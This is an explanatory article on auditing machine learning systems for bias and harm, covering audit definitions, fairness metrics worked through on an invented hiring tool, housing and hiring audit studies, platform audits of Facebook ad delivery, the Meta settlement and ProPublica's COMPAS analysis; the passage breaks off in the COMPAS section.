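# Auditing machine learning systems for bias and harm: methods, findings and the role of research conferences

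## What an audit of a machine learning system is

An audit of a machine learning system checks a specific system against a stated expectation, so that someone has to answer for the result. The auditors are separate from the engineers who built the system. Machine learning systems are programs that derive their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Employers use them to sort job applications, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and the public knows them best as chatbots. Since nobody wrote the rules, reading the code will rarely show whether such a program treats two groups of people alike, so someone has to test it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and firms that carry out audits, reports that algorithmic systems have wrongly denied people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages, among other things.

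Audits of AI systems draw on two traditions. Accountants audit a company's books, usually with its cooperation and often because a law requires it. Social scientists run "audit studies", field experiments in which, for example, researchers send made-up job applications to employers who do not know about the study. Partly because of this mixed background, auditors of AI systems still disagree about who counts as an auditor.

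### The parts of the definition

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, uses a four-part definition to decide which studies to include. An audit must name its target, state an expectation, be independent of the engineers, and have accountability as its purpose.

An audit has to target a specific system or dataset, ideally one in real use. Training a small model to show that hiring software in general could learn to prefer men is not an audit. Birhane and colleagues do accept tests of a widely used open-source component when outsiders cannot inspect the commercial product itself. For instance, one audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software it uses. Such a test is weaker evidence than a test of the product, because the company may have changed the component or added safeguards around it.

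The expectation a system is audited against can be as loose as a company's published AI principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Without one, a measurement describes the system but can't show whether it passes. If a tool offers interviews to 50% of men and 42% of women, someone must decide how large a gap is acceptable before the tool can pass or fail.

Independence, in this definition, means that the auditors work separately from the team that engineered the system, though the same company may employ both. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, define an audit more narrowly, as external and relying only on what can be observed from outside the system. That definition fits the social science tradition well, but it would exclude much of what legislators call an audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, found that policy proposals tended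 to focus on audits that the company itself commissions, pays for and controls.

Accountability is the easiest part of an audit to leave out. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, stresses that after a thorough analysis of performance, the organisation behind the system must still face consequences or otherwise act on the findings. Birhane and colleagues concluded that only some audits of AI systems lead to any change in the product, the company or the law. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* also warns of "audit washing", where a poorly designed audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it.

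### Benchmark scores and software tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. An auditor may well use one to measure a system, but the score by itself shows how a model performs under test conditions, and people mostly encounter models inside products.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary medical services that run the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. This difference matters for safety, but no test of the model alone could detect it. The paper expresses the behaviour B of a system in use as B = f(M, S, C), where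 M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. A test of M can show what B will be only if S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from the same OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the programming interface used for most benchmark testing. The researchers took 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety. By each route, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 answers in all. With search off, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by as much as 8 percentage points and, on one benchmark, reversed which route was more accurate. The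 model gave different answers to up to 21% of questions when the researchers simply repeated them, and it often answered by one route a question that it refused by the other.

Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 points between the two routes, so an API score predicted average accuracy on the website fairly well. It predicted poorly which questions the product would refuse and whether a user would get the same answer twice. The study covers only one company's product, and the differences may be larger or smaller for others.

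Ordinary software testing differs from an audit. Engineers test whether a program meets its specification, but a program can do that and still cause harm. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, compare this to a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes the surrounding land. An AI system can likewise pass every engineering quality check and still break the company's own ethical commitments, because the checks don't cover those commitments.

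Metaxa and colleagues also contrast audits with A/B tests and test suites. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users to learn how the users react, whereas an auditor wants to learn about the system. A test suite gives a pass or fail for each case, but the finding of an audit usually emerges only from many cases taken together. An auditor might need a thousand rejected applicants, for example, to show discrimination that no single rejection could prove.

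The research literature blurs these distinctions. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about audits that examine a model together with the components and setting it works in. Over half did not specify who the auditor was, most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The reviewers judged the work to be closer to evaluation than to formal auditing. About two thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, so some of these gaps reflect how young the field is. The shortage of shared standards is still a problem, because results can't be compared when each auditor chooses its own pass mark.

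### Who audits, and what they can see

In an in-house audit, staff of the company that built or uses the system examine it, working separately from its engineers. In a contracted audit, an outside firm or researcher examines the system under an agreement with the company. An independent auditor has no contract with the company. Journalists, academics and campaigning organisations do most independent audits.

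Writers use conflicting terms for auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external", while Birhane and colleagues reserve that term for auditors with no contract.

| | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Birhane and colleagues | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | first-party | internal | internal |
| Contracted | second-party | internal | external |
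| Independent | third-party | external | third-party |

The term "third-party" needs the most care. Raji and colleagues note that it conventionally covers ostensibly independent bodies engaged to do an audit. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. That assessment was a contracted audit if audits are classified by who has a contract with whom. It is therefore useful to know who paid for an audit that a company calls "third-party".

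What an auditor can learn depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. With a hiring tool, that means submitting applications and reading the scores.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words it might produce next.
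- **White-box access** opens the whole model. The auditor can read its parameters (the numbers that training has set), follow the computation from application to score, and train the model further to see what changes. In a variant that the authors call "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the company made and uses the system: training data, source code, documentation, the results of its own tests.

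White-box access does not include outside-the-box access. For example, someone with a complete copy of a hiring model may not know which past applications it was trained on.

In-house auditors usually see the most. They can examine the model, the training data and earlier versions before launch, when the product is still easy to change. A contracted auditor sees what the agreement allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models typically give outsiders non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that the developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Independent auditors mostly have black-box access, through a public website or an API.

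Auditors with more access to a system tend to have less freedom to publish. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the researchers behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, told Marketplace that companies do not disclose what their in-house auditors find and that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Independent auditors publish their results but have the least access to the system. However, some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets anyone do white-box work without asking permission. Even these developers often keep the training data private.

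### The four stages, with an invented hiring tool

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into finding the harm, setting the standard, measuring, and reporting, though not every audit includes all four. An audit might examine, for example, a program that a delivery company uses to read job applications and decide who gets an interview.

Auditors may start from complaints or look for harms themselves. In this example, a professional network notices that its female members with strong records seldom hear back from the company. This gives the auditors a target (the version of the tool the company now uses), a group that may be losing out (women), and a suspected harm (qualified women do not get interviews).

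**Setting the standard.** The auditors write down two standards before they look at any results, so that nobody can later choose a standard because the tool meets it. The tool should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, a threshold that follows the "four-fifths rule" of US employment practice. Its error rates for men and women should differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

**Measuring.** The company gives the auditors the tool's decisions on 100 men and 100 women. To find out which decisions were right, experienced recruiters interview all 200 people without knowing what the tool decided. They judge 50 of the men and 50 of the women to be qualified.

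| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, tool selects | 45 | 28 |
| Qualified, tool rejects | 5 | 22 |
| Unqualified, tool selects | 5 | 14 |
| Unqualified, tool rejects | 45 | 36 |

The basic fairness measures all come from these eight numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 42/100 = 42% |
| False positive rate | unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 5/50 = 10% | 14/50 = 28% |
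| False negative rate | qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified | 5/50 = 10% | 22/50 = 44% |
| Positive predictive value | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 45/50 = 90% | 28/42 = 67% |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84, so the tool passes the first test. It fails the second badly, because a qualified man has a 10% chance of rejection and a qualified woman has a 44% chance.

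Both results are correct. The impact ratio depends on how many women the tool selects, not on which women, so a lottery that gave interviews to 42 of the 100 women would also score 0.84. The tool is poor at judging women, though good at judging men, and the ratio hides this because unqualified women it selects are counted in place of qualified women it rejects. A single accuracy figure would hide the problem too. The tool is right about 154 of the 200 people, or 77%, which is the average of 90% for men and 64% for women.

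With 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce the gap between selection rates of 50% and 42%, but it is very unlikely to produce a gap between false negative rates of 10% and 44%.

The conflict can also run in the opposite direction. Take another pool of applicants in which 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and a better tool that makes both kinds of error at a rate of 10% for both groups. It selects 54 qualified and 4 unqualified men, 58 in all, and 36 qualified and 6 unqualified women, 42 in all. The error rates match perfectly, yet the impact ratio is 42 ÷ 58 = 0.72, below the threshold. The positive predictive values differ as well, at 93% for men and 86% for women. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then

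selection rate = q × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − q) × false positive rate,

so when q differs between groups, a tool with equal error rates will select them at different rates, unless it is doing no better than chance. Whether that is unfair depends on things outside the table, such as why fewer women in this pool were qualified and whether the recruiters judged them fairly in the first place.

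Whether false positives or false negatives do the damage depends on what the system decides. In hiring, a false negative denies a qualified person an interview. In a system that predicts crime, where a flag can lead to jail, a false positive hurts the person flagged.

An auditor's access to a system limits which measures the auditor can use. An independent auditor who can submit applications to a hiring tool could send invented applications and estimate selection rates without the company's help. But to calculate error rates, the auditor has to know which applicants were qualified, and invented applicants have no job performance to check.

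**Reporting.** The auditors now take their findings to people who can act on them, who could be the company's managers or lawyers, a regulator, or the public, depending on the audit. The report should name the version of the tool, give the size of each group and include both results, because the 0.84 is accurate but would be misleading if the company quoted it alone. The company might then retrain the tool or withdraw it, or a regulator might step in.

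This last stage gets the least technical support. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) divides the process more finely, into seven stages, and catalogues 390 tools for auditors. Of these, 184 help identify and manage standards, 116 help analyse performance, and two help communicate the results.

### Where the research appears

Much of the research on audits appears at conferences, which in computer science do the work that journals do in most other fields. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, other researchers referee it, and the conference publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. Speed is the main attraction. A conference has to decide before its opening date, while a journal can take a year or more over a paper about software that will have changed by then. Since the best-known conferences reject most of what they receive, hiring and promotion committees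 in computer science give an acceptance there much the same weight that other fields give to a journal article. Birhane and colleagues, who describe proceedings as the most common way of sharing work on AI ethics, drew their sample of 341 academic audits largely from them. Four conferences matter most here:

- **FAccT**, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. The ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society.
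- **AIES**, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, is a joint venture of the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.
- **EAAMO**, Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization, concentrates on how algorithms and the design of markets affect disadvantaged groups.
- **NeurIPS**, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest machine learning conferences and covers the whole field, with audits a small part of its programme.

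## From paired job applications to audits of online platforms

Fair housing groups in the United States ran audits with human testers decades before anyone audited software. In a paired test, two testers, for example one white and one Black, go separately to the same agent about the same home. They give matching incomes and family circumstances, and each records what the agent offered. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the method to partnerships between scholars and community groups in the 1950s. It became prominent in the 1960s and 1970s, when new fair housing laws gave the groups rules to enforce.

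### Testers in pairs

The first national study took place in the spring of 1977. About 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped in matched pairs for homes advertised in the newspapers of 40 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979). (HUD is the US Department of Housing and Urban Development.) They completed 3,264 tests. HUD sponsored three more national studies, the latest in 2012, and Oh and Yinger compare their results for pairs of Black and white testers:

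| | White tester favoured, 1977 | Net, 1977 | White tester favoured, 2012 | Net, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental: told the advertised home was available | 30% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| Rental: inspected more homes | 27% | 6% | 18% | 3% |
| Sale: told the advertised home was available | 21% | 10% | 13% | −1% |
| Sale: inspected more homes | 38% | 10% | 37% | 9% |

The net figure subtracts the tests in which the agent favoured the Black tester, because some differences are accidental. For example, a flat may go to someone else between the two visits. Subtracting removes the effect of these accidents if they hurt both groups equally often. But it can also hide discrimination, because an agent who steers Black customers towards one neighbourhood and white customers away from it will favour the Black tester in some tests.

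Agents now rarely deny that an advertised home is available, but in sales tests they still showed white testers more homes than their Black partners about as often in 2012 as in 1977. The comparison is rough, partly because the 1977 testers asked about a type of home and later testers asked about a particular one. The 1977 study also fixed the order of visits, which later studies randomised. Black testers always visited rental agents first, so flats let between the two visits would have left white testers with fewer options and can't explain the 19% gap. White testers went first in the sales tests, so homes sold between visits could have inflated that result.

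The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, applied the method to hiring. It sent ten pairs of male students, each with one Black and one white student, to apply for 476 entry-level jobs in Washington and Chicago. The white students received offers 15% of the time and the Black students 5%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias* (1991).

With only ten pairs, one badly matched pair could change the result substantially. Researchers can match two men on height, dress and accent, but an interviewer may still respond to a difference nobody thought to match. Testers also usually know what the study is about, and may behave a little differently in front of an employer they expect to reject them. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman considered unmatched traits a potentially serious source of bias. Yinger thought serious bias unlikely.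 When HUD's 2000 study recorded the testers' real incomes and education, adjusting for them made little difference, though unrecorded traits could still have biased the results.

### The correspondence test

A correspondence test replaces the testers with written applications, which a researcher can make identical except for the name. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real CVs from two job websites, removed the names and contact details, and altered the rest enough to protect the owners. They used CVs from Boston as templates for Chicago, and vice versa, substituting local schools and employers.

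They used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not think of them as Black names, even though they were far more common among Black babies in the birth records.

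Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered over 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They sent most employers four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one CV a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They collected replies through voicemail boxes and e-mail accounts.

Of the 2,435 CVs with white-sounding names, 9.65% received a callback for an interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. At those rates, applicants with white-sounding names would need to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight more years of work experience. Employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" discriminated just as much as the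 rest.

Assigning names to CVs at random makes it possible to estimate the average effect of a name on callbacks. For each CV, let Y(W) be 1 if the employer would call back an applicant with a white-sounding name and 0 otherwise, and let Y(B) be the same for a Black-sounding name. The effect of the name on that application is Y(W) − Y(B), but nobody can observe both values because each CV goes out under one name. Survey researchers compare different people, and an employer may know things about them that the survey leaves out. With random assignment, the two groups of CVs have on average the same experience, education and employers, and are also alike in anything the researchers failed to measure. The difference between the callback rates therefore estimates the average of Y(W) − Y(B).

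Chance can still make one group of CVs luckier than the other, but in a sample this size it is unlikely to matter much. If callbacks are independent of one another, the standard error of the 3.2-point gap is

√(0.0965 × 0.9035 ÷ 2,435 + 0.0645 × 0.9355 ÷ 2,435) ≈ 0.0078,

or about 0.8 points, so the gap is roughly four times its standard error. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that it stayed significant when they allowed for several replies coming from the same employer.

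Another of their findings is less secure, because it could easily be due to chance. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, which led them to doubt that training programmes alone would close the gap. The difference between those two gains is about 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 by the same kind of calculation.

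The experiment is also weak evidence about any particular employer. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody back. Another 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% the Black-sounding ones, but each employer received at most four CVs, so many of those individual results will be due to chance. Callbacks also do not show who would eventually have got the job, or at what wage.

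### What a name signals

Randomisation shows that the name caused the gap. Employers may have been reacting to race, social class or both, because a name can suggest either.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to test whether employers were really avoiding applicants from poor families. For each name, they looked up the share of mothers who had finished high school. If employers were avoiding poor applicants, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Instead, those names tended to receive fewer callbacks in all four groups (Black and white, men and women), though with only eight or nine names in each group, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

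The weakness of this test is that employers act on what they assume about a name and do not look up birth records. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than white names. One of the five surveys stated the person's education, and respondents still placed people with Black names lower. The gap shrank a good deal when the person had an Ivy League degree.

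Choosing names that suggest a higher class doesn't fully solve the problem. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers favour it. Jalen and Nia, for instance, signal race less clearly than DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who avoids names associated with poverty may measure a smaller gap simply because fewer employers noticed the applicant's race.

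The safest reading of a correspondence test is that it measures the effect of the applicant's name. Real people with that name would still face this discrimination. The test is weaker evidence about how an employer would treat a Black applicant called Emily, or about how much of the gap would remain if employers knew the applicant's class.

### Five ways to audit a platform

Software can also sort people and products unfairly, and regulators faced this problem early. From the 1960s American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that listed flights from many airlines. Travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so American put its own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 US regulators ordered the operators of reservation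 systems to disclose their criteria for ranking flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting the audit study to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper that shares its title with a later survey by Metaxa and colleagues. They set out five designs and noted an important change in the audit's purpose. Housing testers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords and cared little about any one landlord, whereas an auditor of search engines is in practice auditing Google, which is likely to fight back.

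In a **code audit**, researchers obtain the program and read it. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) points out that this can reveal what the designers told the system to optimise. But the harm may appear only when the program runs on particular data. Reddit, a discussion site, published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still argued in public about what part of it did. Publishing code also helps spammers, which is why Reddit kept one piece secret. Giving the code to trusted experts in confidence would keep it from spammers, but the experts would still struggle to predict the program's behaviour by reading it.

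**User survey.** Researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or ask for copies of their searches and results. This gives the platform no grounds to object, and the answers can reveal problems worth investigating, but they can't easily establish a cause. If poorer users see worse search results, the reason might be their income, their location or what they searched for. People also misremember, and many will not discuss their health or finances with a researcher. Saving the pages automatically with software avoids relying on memory, but it raises greater privacy concerns.

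A **scraping audit** uses a program to send many requests to a site and store the responses. A journalist at The Atlantic used scraping in 2014 to find that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 small genres. The method is good for describing public material, such as the share of search results that mention a given word, but it reveals little about how a site treats different people because the requests don't come from realistic users. A small change in a page's layout can also break the program. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats collection through a platform's API as a separate, sixth method. Using an API is easier and more stable than scraping, but the platform chooses what data is available.

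In a **sock puppet audit**, researchers create automated accounts that pose as users and differ in one respect, such as their stated sex, then compare what each account sees. This design comes closest to a correspondence test because the researcher can assign the trait at random. It also allows audits on subjects that people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. However, an account with a few days of scripted activity is a poor copy of a person with years of history, and false accounts may affect the system being measured. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, uses the term "carrier puppet" for a fake account whose activity can affect real users, such as a fake rider who orders real taxis.

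In a **crowdsourced audit**, researchers pay or recruit real people to carry out set tasks and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five methods, largely because it seemed lawful to pay people to do what a program would do, while using a program that poses as a person might not be. Participants bring their own histories, but researchers have much less control over how those participants differ. Paying them is expensive, and by 2021 researchers had shown that the method worked only on desktop computers, although many people use these platforms mainly on their phones.

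### Adverts, searches and prices

Latanya Sweeney, a professor at Harvard, ran one of the first well-known platform audits in 2013. She searched for 2,184 racially associated names and recorded the adverts that Google's system placed beside the results. Some adverts suggested that the person had an arrest record, and an employer looking up an applicant might well have seen one. These adverts were 25% more likely to appear with Black-sounding names, according to a University of Pennsylvania lecture on AI auditing.

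Her audit shows a pattern but doesn't identify who or what produced it. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) gives two possible explanations. Google might have deliberately linked the adverts to Black names, or people searching for those names might have clicked more often on adverts that mentioned arrests, leading a system that favours clicks to show more of them. The person named would suffer the same harm in either case, but each cause would need a different remedy.

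Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, added random assignment. Their program opened many fresh browsers and randomly set the gender in each one's Google advert settings to male or female. All the browsers visited the same job websites, and the program then recorded the adverts they were shown on a news site. Adverts for a coaching service that promised highly paid executive jobs appeared far more often in the "male" browsers than in the "female" ones.

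The browsers differed only in the stated sex, so that setting must have caused the gap, but the researchers couldn't tell why. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its adverts to men, or Google's system might have predicted that men would click. Another possibility is that other companies were paying more to reach women, leaving the coaching service with the cheaper male audience.

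Audits of personalised prices also have to rule out ordinary price changes, because two people may see different prices only because they visited a site at different times. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannák and colleagues paid volunteers to search shopping and travel sites while automated browsers with no history ran the same searches at the same moment. Two of those browsers were identical, so any difference between their results was noise, and only differences beyond that level counted as personalisation. Several of the sites changed prices or the order of products for different users. Some of this personalisation was benign. For example, some travel sites gave lower hotel prices to people who had logged in.

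### Separating the advertiser from the platform

An online advert reaches its audience in two steps, targeting and delivery. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the advert, for example adults in Ohio. In delivery, the platform decides which of those people will see it, using an auction that takes into account the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how each person will respond. If a job advert reaches mostly men, either step could be responsible, and Datta and colleagues could observe only the combined result.

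In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook adverts themselves. They gave the adverts the same budget and eligible audience, ran them at the same time so that they faced the same competition from other advertisers, and changed only the content. If women make up a share T of the eligible audience, and shares A₁ and A₂ of the people who see two different adverts, the platform's contributions are A₁ − T and A₂ − T. The difference between these is A₁ − A₂, so the researchers did not need to know T and could calculate the difference from Facebook's own reports.

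Race was harder to measure, because Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an advert but not their race. The researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which include race, to upload lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from the region Facebook reported. They also repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case the places themselves affected the results.

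Facebook delivered adverts for jobs and housing to audiences that differed sharply by sex and race, although the researchers had asked for the same audience each time. In one test they made the pictures in their adverts almost fully transparent, so that people would see a blank space but software could still read the image. The skew remained, so people's reactions to the pictures could not have caused it. Facebook's system was evidently predicting from the image who would be interested.

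A company could still defend such a skew by arguing that fewer women than men are qualified for the job, because US law treats qualifications as a legitimate reason for a difference. To rule out this explanation, Imana and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of real jobs that needed the same qualifications but had workforces with different gender balances. One pair consisted of delivery jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are mostly male, and Instacart, a grocery service whose drivers include more women.

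On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a more male audience than the Instacart one, and the other pairs showed the same kind of skew. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. That makes it hard to argue that every system that predicts interest must produce this skew, though whether an audit detects skew also depends on how many people the adverts reach.

### The settlement with Meta

The US government's case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, dealt with both steps. It began as a complaint by HUD under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The Justice Department filed suit and settled on the same day, 21 June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the settlement's two main obligations were that Meta stop offering a tool that used protected characteristics to find people eligible for housing adverts, and that it build a new system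 to reduce the disparities caused by its own personalisation. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, Meta also paid $115,054, a trivial sum for the company but the largest penalty the Act then allowed.

Meta's new Variance Reduction System compares the people eligible for a housing advert with the people who actually see it. IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* quotes the government as expecting it to "substantially reduce" differences by sex and estimated race. If women make up half of the eligible audience but 38% of those who see the advert, the system has a 12-point gap to close. This gap is close to what Ali and colleagues measured. The system takes the eligible audience as given and can't correct an unfair choice of that audience, so the settlement separately barred targeting options related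 to protected characteristics.

Meta and the government agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's compliance figures and issued reports that June and October. This was a contracted audit in the terms used here, but a court backed it, which gave Guidehouse a standing that outside researchers lack.

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last through 27 June 2026, a date that has now passed. Unless the parties or the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to submit the system to outside review, and anyone who wants to know whether the system still works would have to repeat the kind of audit that Ali and colleagues ran. The settlement covered housing, while job adverts, which Imana and colleagues studied, fall under different laws.

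### Scraping, fake accounts and the law

For years such audits carried a risk of prosecution in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid scraping and fake accounts, so a prosecutor could argue that an auditor who broke the terms had no authorisation. Sandvig and colleagues reported that one of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They also cited Andrew Auernheimer, who had been sentenced to three and a half years in prison after collecting data from a public AT&T website. An appeals court threw out his conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

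Christian Sandvig and several other researchers then sued the government, arguing that the Act stopped them from testing websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The researchers' plans were therefore lawful, and the judge dismissed the case without ruling on their free speech argument. A district court's reading does not bind other courts, but the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly the next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

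These rulings reduced the risk of prison, but a platform could still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of members of the NYU Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Closing the accounts also cut the researchers off from Facebook's public archive of political adverts.

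Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it to act. The argument has some force in general, because a volunteer can consent to share their own feed but not their friends' posts. Facebook had also already faced a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of users through an academic's app.

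The researchers replied that their extension collected adverts but not friends' posts. The people who had not consented were advertisers, who had paid to have their messages seen. An official at the Commission then wrote to Facebook that its commitments did not prevent it from making exceptions for research in the public interest, which undercut the claim that Facebook had no choice. The volunteers had agreed to take part, so the privacy case against this project looks weak, though a tool that copied whole pages would be harder to defend.

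Auditors have ethical obligations too, since most audit studies deceive people and use their time without consent. In 2001 a professor at Columbia University's business school sent restaurants letters falsely claiming food poisoning, to study how they handled complaints. Owners sued, and the dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment". Sandvig and colleagues accept that deception is justified only if the research question is important. But they point out that scholars approved of housing tests that took up hours of honest landlords' time, while an automated audit uses a negligible amount of a large platform's processing. They wanted Congress to exempt audits in the public interest from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and scholarly associations to stop treating a company's terms of service as binding on researchers. The European Union has since given approved researchers a legal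 right to request data from the largest platforms.

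## Audits of risk scores, face analysis and health algorithms, 2016 to 2019

Auditors of online platforms could rarely calculate error rates, because nobody can say who ought to have seen an advert for an executive job. In three well-known cases between 2016 and 2019, however, auditors could check a criminal risk score against later arrests, face analysis software against the known identities of people in photographs, and a health algorithm against medical records.

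### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that courts and other criminal justice agencies in the United States buy from Northpointe, now called equivant. In counties that use it, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into several scores from 1 to 10. The score discussed here predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime (recidivism). Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

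*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica in May 2016, tested COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. The reporters chose Broward because it used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the records to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found an error in 3.75%.

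ProPublica's reporters counted a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervising agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. Of the 7,214 people in this part of the analysis, 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

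| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate (share rearrested) | 51% | 39% |

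Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who were not rearrested to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. When the reporters counted only high scores, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white ones, so grouping medium scores with high ones did not create the gap. Comparing accuracy by race would not have revealed the gap, because the score ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups (62.3% of pairs in the right order for Black defendants, 62.5% for white).

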